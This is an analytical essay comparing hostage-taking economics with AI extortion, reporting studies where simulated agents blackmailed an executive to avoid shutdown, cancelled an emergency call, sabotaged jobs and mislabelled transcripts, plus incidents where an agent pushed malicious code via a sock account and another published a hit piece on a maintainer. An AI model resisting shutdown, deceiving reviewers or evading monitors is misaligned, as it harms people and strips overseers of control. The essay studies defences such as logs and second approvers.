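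The government had also changed its policy. In 1975 officials seem to have been swayed by the argument that if the state let Lorenz die, it would still have to give in to later kidnappers, and his death would have achieved nothing. Seven weeks after Lorenz's release, the RAF occupied the West German embassy in Stockholm and demanded the release of 26 prisoners. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt refused, and he came to regard the exchange for Lorenz as a serious mistake. By the time the RAF seized Schleyer, police had rearrested one of the five freed prisoners after a shoot-out.

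Refusing did not end such kidnappings right away, since the RAF abducted Schleyer more than two years after Stockholm. The RAF may have thought the government would give in for someone so prominent, or wanted its leaders back badly enough to try despite poor odds. The Lorenz case suggests that an exchange might have saved Schleyer, but his death does not prove that it would have.

Schleyer's family asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the exchange. The judges agreed that the state has a duty to protect every life, but said it must also protect its citizens as a group. They left the government to decide how to meet these duties. They said the exchange for Lorenz did not entitle Schleyer to one, because equal treatment did not require the same decision in every kidnapping. They also argued that a fixed legal rule would let terrorists predict what the state would do.

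That is a strong objection to a rule that the state must always give in, but a weaker one to a rule that it must never give in, because kidnappers who were certain of a refusal would have no reason to demand prisoners. It is hard to make them certain, though. In 1975 the interior ministry doubted that announcing a policy of refusal in advance would have prevented the Lorenz kidnapping, because a government might have to soften the policy once a hostage's life was at stake.

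## An AI that demands not to be shut down: Anthropic's blackmail experiment

West Germany had to fly five prisoners to Aden to meet the demands of Peter Lorenz's kidnappers. If an AI system makes threats to prevent its own shutdown, its operator only has to leave it running to comply. In June 2025, Anthropic published a study in which models from several developers made such threats inside a simulated company.

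### The five o'clock wipe

The researchers had each model play Alex, an AI agent that could read emails and send messages on its own at an invented company called Summit Bridge. In the main version, Alex's instructions were to promote American industrial competitiveness. Alex could learn from the emails that the company was adopting a global outlook, that an executive named Kyle Johnson would wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and install a replacement, and that Kyle was having an affair.

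Other emails discouraged milder responses. In *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, the legal scholar Peter Salib (2025) mentions versions in which colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind. *Good Models, Bad Choices*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, adds that the company's decision makers were unavailable. One Claude model threatened to send details of the affair to "all relevant parties" and wrote to Kyle, "Cancel the 5pm wipe, and this information remains confidential."

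The team tested 16 models and counted a response as blackmail only if another model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, judged it an attempt at blackmail and a program found the right email address and threatening words in it. The rates in the table come from Willison's *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post that quotes the study at length, except for one from Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

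| Model | Developer | Runs with blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 95% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

When the researchers removed the threats to both the model and its goal, none of the 16 models blackmailed anyone. The only lapse was a single run in which Meta's Llama 4 Maverick leaked confidential information.

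The threat of replacement was enough by itself to make the models misbehave. Salib reports that they still did so at high rates in another version, where the new system had the same goals as Alex. Claude Opus 4 reasoned that Kyle's assurance about the new system's priorities "cannot be verified". According to CivAI's *When AI Chooses Harm Over Failure*, a live demonstration that reproduces the experiment, the researchers tried eight goals and saw blackmail with all of them. Many models resorted to blackmail even without a goal. Explicit safety instructions made harmful behaviour less common but did not eliminate it.

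### Whether the models believed it

A model might threaten Kyle because it has realized he is fictional. To check this, the researchers told Claude Opus 4 to first consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed him far more often when it concluded in its written reasoning that the situation was real. Salib infers that models may behave worse in real companies than in experiments.

That may be so, but the researchers sorted these runs by what the model wrote and could not assign it a belief at random. The runs in which Opus 4 failed to notice the staging may have differed in other ways, such as less careful reasoning overall. Salib also acknowledges that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Opus 4 was only playing along with what it knew was a test.

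### A scenario designed for blackmail

Critics object that the researchers built the scenario to get this result, and the researchers largely agree. *Was Anthropics case study where agents used blackmail to avoid shutdown debunked?* quotes a post by Aengus Lynch, who led the study, saying that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to trigger blackmail in Claude. The team wrote that it had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm". It also warned of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, named after the playwright's rule that a gun on stage must eventually go off. A model that finds an affair and a shutdown notice in the same short batch of emails may assume it should use both.

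The team had reasons to want a dramatic result. Lynch said he hoped to alert the field before such behaviour appeared outside the laboratory. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers something "visceral enough to land with people". *Good Models, Bad Choices* concludes that if skilled researchers had to work this hard to produce blackmail, current models are fairly safe.

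Salib defends the study by pointing out that, unlike an earlier experiment, it did not tell models that nothing mattered except their goal. The prompts, which Lynch developed on Claude, also worked on other developers' models, so they were not just exploiting a quirk of Claude. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* calls for a measure of how strongly a prompt pushes a model to act. Researchers could then compare their prompts with those that businesses write.

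The criticism is right that the 96% rate describes one scenario, which the team found by searching for it, and does not predict how often agents in real companies will blackmail anyone. But it doesn't affect the control runs, which show that the threat of replacement changed what the models did. A more important limitation for extortion is that the researchers scored Alex's email and not Kyle's answer, so they learned nothing about how often a real executive would give in, or for how long.

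### Follow-ups in 2026

In May 2026 Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reported that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had never made a threat in the blackmail test. In a longer technical version, *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace the original behaviour to a gap in the Claude 4 models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of conversations in which the model had no tools to act with. They think that the model, when put in the role of an agent, treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in science fiction might. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

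Training Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which it avoided harmful behaviour in similar situations reduced such behaviour on three tests only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also included ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. Training on a much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised a person facing an ethical dilemma, lowered the rate just as much.

Anthropic trained only two of its released models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, on scenarios resembling the test. They were also the two models in CivAI's demonstration that refrained from blackmail but recognised that they were being tested. Sonnet 4.5 called the scenario "specifically designed to see if I'll compromise my ethics". Their good results are therefore weak evidence of how they would behave in a real office. Later Claude models did not have that training, so their results are stronger evidence, but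 the experiment was famous by then and their training data may have included descriptions of it. Anthropic acknowledges that its audits cannot yet rule out that Claude would take catastrophic action on its own.

Other developers cannot assume that similar training will work for them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained three versions of gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on written principles that included avoiding harm. In the 2025 study's scenarios, two of the versions took harmful actions somewhat more often than the original model, and the third did so about as often. Researchers at Anthropic made blackmail more likely by stimulating patterns inside a model that correspond to desperation, though they do not claim that the model feels desperate.

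Newer models have failed in other ways. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, describe simulations in which agents secretly changed code, helped with fraud, falsely labeled transcripts and coached people to disclose confidential information. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports that agents covered up fraud and violent crime. In June 2025 Anthropic knew of no agent that had behaved like Alex in real use. A year later, Lynch and colleagues cited a real case in which an agent had tried to coerce a programmer, though over rejected code rather than a shutdown.

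### How Kyle would pay

If Kyle gives in, he sends nothing to Alex, which stays on the machines where it was already running. Police have no drop to watch, and banks and exchanges have no transfer to record. Karstadt's courier had to board a train with a package, while Kyle only has to cancel the wipe. His colleagues might notice that it never happened, but in some versions of the experiment they had argued against it and would probably be pleased.

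Alex can also easily check that Kyle has complied, whereas Lorenz's kidnappers needed a coded message on television to learn that the prisoners were safe. If Alex is still running just after five, Kyle has met its demand so far, although he may only have postponed the wipe.

In the formula for an extortionist's expected gain, the chance of capture through collection, d, is therefore about 0, and the share kept, k, is about 1. The cost of the attempt, C, is the effort of writing one email. The loss from capture, L, is also close to zero, because Alex already faces a wipe at five o'clock and would lose almost nothing if the company punished blackmail with the same wipe. If Alex cares only about staying on, almost any chance of success makes the threat worth sending.

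Salib proposes that the law give AI systems incentives directly, perhaps by imposing duties on them or granting them powers. This might raise L by giving a system something else to lose, but only if the system responded to such incentives.

Kyle is also a more promising target than the company. The scandal would fall mainly on him, while the company would bear most of the burden of keeping a system it wanted to replace. In Baumann's terms, Kyle loses little by giving in compared with what he would lose by refusing. But he would be leaving an agent that had just blackmailed him with access to his email.

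### A blackmailer at a known address

The lack of a handover helps Alex less than it would help a kidnapper. Police watch a drop mainly because they don't know who is coming. In the Stempel case, the FBI had no suspects until someone spent the ransom at a clothes shop. Alex has told Kyle who is threatening him, and the company knows which machines Alex runs on, so a stakeout could add almost nothing.

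Everyone knew the hijackers of the Lufthansa aircraft in 1977 were in Mogadishu, but the police unit had to storm the plane without getting the hostages killed. Similarly, the company can reach Alex at any time but needs to do so before Alex sends the details of the affair.

An agent that makes a demand is in one respect easier to deal with than one that acts in secret. In one of the simulations by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that its team was about to run. It reasoned that cancelling the job would alert everyone, so it replaced a file with one full of zeros, which let the job finish normally without doing what the team wanted. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs, and in 11 of them it hid what it had done. Lynch and colleagues had searched for a scenario that would produce such failures, so these rates are not forecasts. They also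 report similar sabotage by a simulated agent facing shutdown.

The 2025 study also tested a starker scenario, which the researchers called extremely contrived. Kyle was trapped in an overheated server room, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Claude Opus 4 cancelled it in 65% of runs. It made no demand because it did not need Kyle's agreement. An agent has a reason to extort someone when it needs their cooperation to get what it wants, and it then has to reveal that it is making a threat.

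### What a day of operation is worth

Leaving Alex on is a continuing concession. Kyle has to grant it again every day, and the company can withdraw it once the threat has gone. Let v be the value to Alex of one more day of operation, and let h be the chance that the company disarms the threat on any given day. If Kyle gives in, Alex gets the first day for certain. It gets the second with probability 1 − h, the third with probability (1 − h)², and so on. The concession is therefore worth

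v + (1 − h)v + (1 − h)²v + … = v/h

If h is 0.1, this comes to 10v, or ten days of operation on average.

| Daily chance of disarming the threat (h) | Expected days of operation | Chance that Alex is still on after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | Almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 4% |
| 0.02 | 50 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 74% |

A kidnapper who escapes with banknotes can keep them for good, but Alex gains only the time it has already been running. The company also benefits from delay, as the police searching for Schleyer did. It can pretend to give in and keep Alex running for an afternoon while it cuts off Alex's access to email. Kyle can tell his wife or the board about the affair himself. If either step is likely to succeed within a day, h is close to 1 and the threat gains Alex little more than a day.

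The formula assumes that h stays the same, but an agent left in place may use the time to make itself harder to remove. Suppose h is 0.1 for the first ten days and then drops to 0.01 because Alex has found more secrets. The expected time rises from 10 days to about 41. So although the company can take this concession back, it should do so soon.

The formula also gives every day equal value. In the experiment, Grok 3 Beta planned only to pressure Kyle into "delaying the wipe". If a system needs one more hour to do something irreversible, the company gains little from being able to switch it off the next morning.

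Like a kidnapper paid in coins that can be cancelled, Alex has a reason to keep its hostage, because it can expect to be wiped as soon as it is harmless. Its hostage is a piece of information, which takes no effort to hold and which Alex cannot convincingly give back.

### When switching it off is not enough

The argument that a known and revocable threat is manageable depends on four conditions, and it weakens if any of them fails.

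Shutting Alex down stops the threat only if the threat depends on Alex still running. If the harm would still occur after a shutdown, the company has to deal with the secret itself, and h is only the chance that the company finds and blocks the threat in some other way, or that Kyle confesses.

The system also has to be in one place. If copies exist on machines outside the company's control, the company can't silence the blackmailer by shutting it down, and the blackmailer still gets what it wanted, which was to keep running. An AI that first demands a copy of its weights would be asking for this protection.

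The company also needs to know who sent the threat. An anonymous message demanding that Alex stay on suggests that Alex sent it, but a colleague who opposed the replacement or an outsider could have written it. With a money ransom, police could hope that the sender would reveal himself by collecting it. Here the sender has nothing to collect, so the company may have to investigate its staff as well as its software. If 20 of its agents could have sent the message, it can suspend them all, but it loses their work while it looks for the one that sent it.

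Finally, whoever receives the threat has to tell somebody. In Anthropic's scenario, Kyle may not, because Alex writes to him about what he most wants to hide and proposes that they both keep quiet. If Kyle complies in secret, the company won't know about a threat that it could otherwise end in minutes. If there is a 1% chance each day that he confesses or somebody finds the email, and the company then acts at once, Alex will run for 100 days on average.

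### Watching the threat and the decision

Alex collects no ransom, so an observer could detect the blackmail only by noticing the threat itself or the decision to leave Alex on. A company could require a second person to approve cancelling a shutdown and record the reason. Kyle would then have to lie to a colleague, who might question him. But he could say that the new system was not ready or that the old one worked well. In versions of the experiment where his colleagues had wanted to keep Alex, they would have little reason to doubt him.

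Checking an agent's outgoing messages would be more direct. The researchers did something similar to score the experiment, using one model to recognise blackmail and a program to look for threatening words. A company could run such a check before delivery and send any suspicious message to someone other than the recipient. This would catch Alex's blunt email to Kyle but could miss a polite one that merely mentioned the affair and the wipe in the same paragraph.

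A model that checks another model's messages may not be neutral. Lynch and colleagues asked models to label transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's orders on ethical grounds. The correct label was "non-compliant", but the researchers told the models that transcripts with this label would help train such refusals out of future models. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 85.6% of its answers. When the researchers told it that the wrong label would discourage refusals instead, the figure fell to 16.7%.

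Stricter definitions reduced the 85.6% to 6.7%, mostly because the model now declined to give either label. Those transcripts involved refusals to help with surveillance or with distressing experiments on AI systems. A model might have less sympathy for blackmail, but it might also see an agent's attempt to avoid replacement as worth protecting. Models from other developers made far fewer errors. Lynch and colleagues give rates for four of them, ranging from 1% to 14%. They caution that they chose transcripts about values that Claude models hold strongly, so another developer's model might be just as biased about something else.

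## An AI that demands acceptance of its code or wider permissions: pressure on software maintainers in 2026

Anyone can propose a change to an open-source program, one whose code is public. The proposal is called a pull request, and a maintainer decides whether to merge it into the program. If an AI agent demands that its code be merged, the concession it seeks is the maintainer's approval. In 2026, agents put pressure on real maintainers in at least two cases, and the maintainers refused both times.

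### One agent with two accounts

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how people could misuse new models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of an exercise in which agents had to break into a simulated network and find protected data. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

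In the most serious run, in late July, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 found a real project online and wrongly concluded that it was connected to the exercise. It sent the project a pull request containing malicious code. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student in Texas, warned the maintainer in the public discussion. The agent denied the accusation, altered its code, and then used a second account to say that it had reviewed the code and found no problem.

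Demir did not realise he was arguing with software, and he began to doubt his conclusion when two accounts contradicted him. He ran the code in an isolated environment and confirmed that it was malicious, and the maintainer closed the request. AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. It has found no resulting harm.

The published accounts mention no threat to the maintainer, so this was deception and social pressure rather than extortion. An extortionist tries to make the victim afraid to refuse, but this agent relied on making approval look safe.

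Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. These figures don't reliably show which model is more dangerous, because the runs affected one another. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that agents in three other runs, including the GPT-5.6 Sol run, used a login credential that a Mythos 5 agent had left in public.

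AISI accepts some of the blame. In several runs, its instructions wrongly led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the permitted scope, although some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI also had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people. Schneier (2026) read the published prompt and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking any.

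It is also unclear whether the agent knew that the people were real. The Hacker News reports that the agent rejected one plan because of the risk of real harm but decided, shortly before opening the pull request, that the website hosting the project was probably genuine. AISI had access only to summaries of the model's reasoning.

### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he closed a pull request from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun because the project required contributions to come from people. The agent researched him and published an 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and "gatekeeping". In a comment linking to the post, it wrote, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

 

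The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* (2026), a public record of harm involving AI, dates the post to 11 February and lists six reports about the case. This appears to be the real case of coercion over rejected code that Lynch and colleagues cited. The events on matplotlib's public pages are well documented, but it is less certain who decided on the attack. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* refers to an "alleged" agent and notes that people had posed as agents elsewhere.

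In Shambaugh, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the maintainer gives his own odds.

He estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the post without orders, a 20% chance that its operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the post appeared eight hours into that period. This is good evidence that software was doing the posting, but the operator could still have sent it an order. The operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it beforehand.

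The comment that Willison quotes sets no condition. The agent had already published its attack, so it was retaliating and pressing Shambaugh to change his mind. An extortionist would have offered to withhold the post in return for approval. But retaliation can also work as a threat against other people. A maintainer who has read about Shambaugh may expect the same treatment for rejecting an agent's code, even if the agent makes no threat. The agent later apologised but left the post up, and it did not get its code accepted.

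### What a merge leaves behind

If either maintainer had given in, the agent would have received its concession in public. A project's version history shows each change, when it happened, and which accounts proposed and approved it. Developers keep their own copies of this history, so they can notice if somebody alters it later. Kidnappers try to keep strangers away from the handover, but an agent trying to get its code into a public project has to let everyone see it. Demir found the malicious code even though he had no role in the project.

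The record identifies an account, which may reveal little about who controls it. Two accounts in the AISI case belonged to one agent. Shambaugh knew the name MJ Rathbun from the start but could not find out who ran it. Losing an account is also a small penalty. After Demir exposed the AISI agent, it considered continuing under a new identity. In the expected-gain formula, the chance of detection may be high, but L, the loss from capture, is tiny unless detection leads to the operator or the machine.

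When a maintainer reverts a merge, the change is removed from the current version but not from computers that have already installed it. The Hacker News notes that the malicious code would have reached people working on the project and anyone who later downloaded its installers. If 300 people a day install a program and the maintainers take four days to notice the problem, reverting the change protects people who install it afterward but leaves 1,200 computers infected.

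Four days may be optimistic for the defenders. In a separate incident that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 published malware in a public store of Python packages, and 15 real systems ran it within an hour. But if the code is harmless, reverting it undoes nearly everything. If matplotlib's maintainers had tried to stop the attacks on Shambaugh by merging the agent's change, they could have easily removed it a week later.

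### Permissions inside a company

Suppose an agent threatens a company's administrator and demands permission to email people outside the company, and she grants it by changing one setting. A stranger like Demir can't see the change, and the company has a record of it only if its software keeps one.

| | Code merged into a public project | Permission granted inside a company |
|---|---|---|
| What the payer gives | Approval of a change | A new setting |
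| Who can see it | Anyone | Whoever can read the company's logs |
| What it reveals about the taker | An account, perhaps under a false name | Usually which agent received the permission |
| What the payer can take back | The change, but not installed copies | The permission, but not what the agent did with it |

A log is of little use if the administrator can edit it, because the agent can demand that she delete the entry too. The new permission might also let the agent edit the log directly. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, points out that investigators normally treat records as traces of what a suspect did, but the agent in the AISI case changed some of the records by editing its earlier public activity to look harmless.

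The matplotlib case shows how poor private records can be even when nobody is under threat. MJ Rathbun's operator had told the agent to handle comments by itself, with messages such as "you respond, dont ask me", but this grant of autonomy existed only in a private chat. The agent was also allowed to edit the file describing its personality, and the operator did not know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared there. A dated copy outside the agent's reach would have settled when it was added.

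Neither agent had to threaten anyone to get the permissions it used. AISI routinely granted internet access, and the operator found it convenient not to be asked for approval. Measures against extorted permissions would therefore also have to cover permissions that people give freely, which are probably far more common.

### Records that somebody else holds

A company could immediately copy every permission change to a record, held by an auditor or another department, that neither the administrator nor the agent can alter. The administrator could still give in, but she could not hide that the permission had changed. This would restore some of the exposure that a public version history provides.

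Such a record costs little to store but takes time to read. The AISI exercise produced more than 212,000 messages (Mitchell, 2026, *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*). At ten seconds each, a person would need about 590 hours to read them. Permission changes are much rarer than messages, so a company can have someone check those first. The outside holder also learns a lot about how the company works, which some companies will dislike.

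The record shows what changed but not why, so an administrator under threat can give a harmless reason, as Kyle could for cancelling the wipe. The record also doesn't help if the agent needs the permission for only ten minutes and nobody looks until the next day. AISI had this problem in July, when general security monitoring detected the activity after it had happened. AISI is now building monitoring that can block an action as it happens. The Hacker News reports that this will include a second model that reviews each action before it runs, which is difficult in hacking exercises because permitted and forbidden actions look alike.

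### A second person's approval

Specialists quoted after the AISI case warned against relying on one person's judgement. In an invented example, a pressured reviewer gives in 20% of the time. If a second reviewer is equally likely to give in and decides independently, both approve only 4% of the time. But real reviewers influence each other. If the second follows the first in half of all cases and decides independently in the rest, both approve 12% of the time.

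The second approver must also be a different person, because the AISI agent needed only two accounts to make its code seem independently reviewed. An AI reviewer can't simply replace that person, because the same agent also planted instructions for any AI coding tools the maintainers might use.

The main drawback of a second review is delay, and small projects may have nobody to do it. If a project receives 40 requests a week and each second review takes 15 minutes, somebody has to spend ten extra hours a week on them, often unpaid. Demir did this work by chance. AISI admits that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. In SC Media's *AI agents caught using social engineering in UK security tests*, the security executive Justin Beals recommends formal checks on every contribution for this reason, although he wrongly credits an AISI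 researcher with stopping the attack.

Requiring two people to approve a request does little against an agent that can threaten both of them, or one that publishes an attack after they refuse. Even if Matplotlib had had ten reviewers, the agent could still have written about Shambaugh.

### Permissions that expire

A permission can also expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. An agent that extorted such a permission would need the administrator to keep renewing it, and each renewal would give her colleagues another chance to notice the threat. The earlier formula for a continuing concession applies, with a renewal period in place of a day. If each monthly renewal has a 10% chance of exposing the threat, the agent keeps its permission for ten months on average.

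Shorter periods help less than one might expect, because people who renew dozens of permissions every morning soon stop reading them. If daily renewal cut the chance of exposure to 0.5% each time, the agent would keep its permission for about 200 days instead of 300, while the company would do 30 times as much paperwork. Legitimate work would also stop whenever somebody forgot a renewal. Short periods make sense for the few permissions that could allow serious damage.

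Expiry does not stop an agent that can finish its work before the first deadline. It does not suit accepted code either, because maintainers cannot remove a useful repair every month until someone approves it again.

### Identifiers for agents

Beals recommends giving each agent its own identity, with separate access controls and monitoring, so that its actions do not appear under the name of the employee who deployed it. Inside a company, this is mostly administrative work. Separate identities would show which agent received a permission, but not whether it got the permission by threatening someone.

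On the open internet, an identifier would have to lead to a responsible person. Shambaugh calls for rules that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners, hold operators liable, and require platforms to enforce them. He points out that the big AI companies cannot supervise models that people run on their own computers. A platform could ask operators to register, but the AISI agent pretended to be human, so it presumably would not have registered. To catch it, the platform would have to check the identity of human contributors too, including volunteers with good reasons to stay anonymous.

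The platform also has to keep the record after an agent causes trouble. Shambaugh asked GitHub, which hosts matplotlib's code, not to delete MJ Rathbun's account, so the public could still see what had happened. AISI and GitHub removed material that AISI's agents had left behind, which protects other users but leaves outsiders with less to examine.

With a working identifier, Shambaugh could have contacted the agent's operator on the first day. That might not have stopped the agent, because the operator knew it was theirs and still left it running for six days after the post appeared.

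## An AI that demands computing power: customer checks and chip location

A company can give an agent wider permissions at no cost by changing a setting. Computing power, or compute, costs money for as long as the agent uses it, because somebody has to supply chips, electricity and cooling. Cloud providers, which rent out machines over the internet, measure this use to bill their customers. Unlike Alex, which demanded only to stay on, an AI that extorts rented compute therefore leaves a record of what it has taken.

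### The company's own chips and rented ones

Suppose an AI agent at an AI developer threatens an engineer and demands the use of 1,000 chips. If the developer has its own data centre, the engineer can raise the agent's quota in the scheduler, the program that decides which jobs run on which chips, without signing a contract or paying a bill. The data centre may not use more electricity either, since a busy developer would have used those chips for another job. Colleagues whose jobs now take longer to start are the most likely to notice. But if the developer has 100,000 chips, the agent has taken only 1% of them, and the delay will look like the result of ordinary demand.

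If the engineer rents the chips from a cloud provider instead, he needs an account and a way to pay. The provider, an outside party, keeps billing records that neither he nor the agent can edit.

The agent could also extort money and rent the chips itself, which is the version most like an ordinary ransom. It would then need its own account and, if the ransom came in cryptocurrency, either a provider that accepts cryptocurrency or somebody to convert it.

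In the last two cases, the agent can't run on the rented chips until somebody copies its weights there, but even without that it could use the chips for other work, such as training a different model.

### What a provider can see

A provider can learn a good deal without reading a customer's data.

| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and payment | Who is responsible for the account | Whether that person is acting freely |
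| Number of chips and hours | How big the job is | What the job is for |
| Electricity use | Steady, heavy use for weeks suggests training; use that rises and falls with the time of day suggests a service with customers | Scientific simulations can look like training |
| Network traffic | Heavy traffic between the chips suggests one large job; many small exchanges with the outside suggest a service | What the messages contain, if the customer encrypts them |

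The customer information in the first row is often limited. The US Commerce Department asked how cloud providers identify their customers, and *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, summarises the replies. Companies and industry groups said that there was no standard set of information, but that providers normally required an email address and a payment method. An agent could probably supply an email address by itself, since one of the agents in AISI's tests managed two accounts on a code-hosting site.

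The number of chips and the hours of use are much harder to fake, because the provider measures them itself. A customer can disguise its pattern of use, but this costs money. An agent that leaves its chips idle half the time to make a training run look like something else must pay for twice as many chip-hours.

### A thousand chips or sixteen

The table is based on a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Real prices depend on the chip and the contract, but a different price would change both columns in the same proportion. The power figures are based on 700 watts per chip, about the maximum for Nvidia's widely used H100, and exclude cooling.

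| | 1,000 chips | 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per day | $48,000 | $768 |
| Cost per 30 days | $1,440,000 | $23,040 |
| Power for the chips alone | 700 kilowatts | 11 kilowatts |
| Time needed for 24,000 chip-hours | 1 day | 62.5 days |

Whether a grant stands out depends on the payer's usual spending as well as on the size of the grant. A company that normally spends $10 million a month on cloud services would see its bill rise by 14% if it rented the 1,000 chips, and somebody in the finance department would probably ask why. Sixteen chips would add 0.2%, which is less than the bill is likely to vary anyway. At a start-up that spends $50,000 a month, the same sixteen chips would add 46%.

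An agent that takes fewer chips has to wait longer for the same amount of computing. In principle, 24,000 chip-hours cost $48,000 regardless of the number of chips, but sixteen chips would take two months, which leaves more time for someone to discover the threat. The biggest training jobs would take far too long on sixteen chips, if they would run at all. But many large models can run on one or two servers with eight chips each, so an AI that mainly needs somewhere to run may not have to demand enough chips to attract attention.

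The cost also gives the payer a reason to stop. If avoiding the threatened harm is worth $1 million to the company, 1,000 chips will have cost more than that after 21 days. A company that expects the arrangement to last longer would do better to refuse at the outset. Sixteen chips would take more than three and a half years to cost that much. A patient agent would therefore do well to ask for few chips, whereas a kidnapper who risks his freedom at each handover wants a large sum at once.

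### Checking who rents computing power

The Commerce Department published its proposed rule in January 2024 to deal with foreign hackers. They could rent American servers, use them for an attack and quickly move on to others, sometimes through foreign resellers that kept no record of their customers' identities. The proposal had three main parts:

- American cloud providers would have to verify the identity of foreign customers and make sure that their foreign resellers did the same.
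- They would have to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large AI model that could help with hacking. According to FedScoop, the report would include the customer's name, address, phone number and IP address, which identifies an internet connection.
- The department could restrict or ban accounts linked to countries or people with a record of malicious hacking.

A provider could ask to be exempt from the identity checks if it followed approved security practices.

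The department had already asked for comments in 2021 and received 21. Most expected the rules to be a burden, and some thought they would be useless because competent criminals would evade an identity check. Others warned that foreign customers would move to providers outside the United States to avoid the threat of restrictions. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected to the 2024 version on behalf of businesses and of users who care about the privacy and security of their data. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, shared the government's aim but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the measures would be ineffective.

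The objection about evasion is serious for AI extortion, because an agent that can frighten an engineer into renting chips can also frighten someone into opening an account in their own name. The objection about foreign providers matters too, since chips in any country would serve the agent's purpose. But even a check that is easy to evade can be worthwhile, because it forces the agent to involve another person, who may talk.

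A binding rule with a different target from the proposed one took effect on 19 November 2026. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) explain in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Chinese AI developers had been using overseas data centres to rent chips that American export controls kept them from buying. The rule is meant to close this route, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

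The new rule applies mainly to chip suppliers, who need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other listed countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that this equals about 750 H100 chips. At the assumed $2 an hour each, those chips would cost $36,000 a day.

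A supplier has to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and who owns those customers, to show that it did not know of a forbidden use. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve the matter before going ahead. The rule also covers customers who get access through an intermediary, and chips that a data centre already owns if it starts using them for a restricted customer. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

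The limit indicates how much computing power the US government regards as significant. The invented grant of 1,000 chips is above it, and sixteen chips are about 2% of it. The limit applies to a single data centre or to several that work as one, so an agent that rented 500 chips from each of two unconnected providers would presumably stay below it at both. But if the coerced engineer works for an American company, the new rule would not apply to his purchase, whatever its size. The identity checks proposed in 2024 would not have applied either, because they were for foreign customers.

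### Checking where chips are

Export controls also depend on chips staying where the buyer said they would be. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes smugglers who import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them and send them on to China. Erich Grunewald, who researches the control of computing power, told Transformer that a shipment can range from a handful of chips to 10,000.

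One way to catch this relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A "landmark" server at a known place sends a message to the chip, and the chip replies with a cryptographic proof of its identity. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives t milliseconds after the server sent its message, the chip is at most

d = 100 × t kilometres

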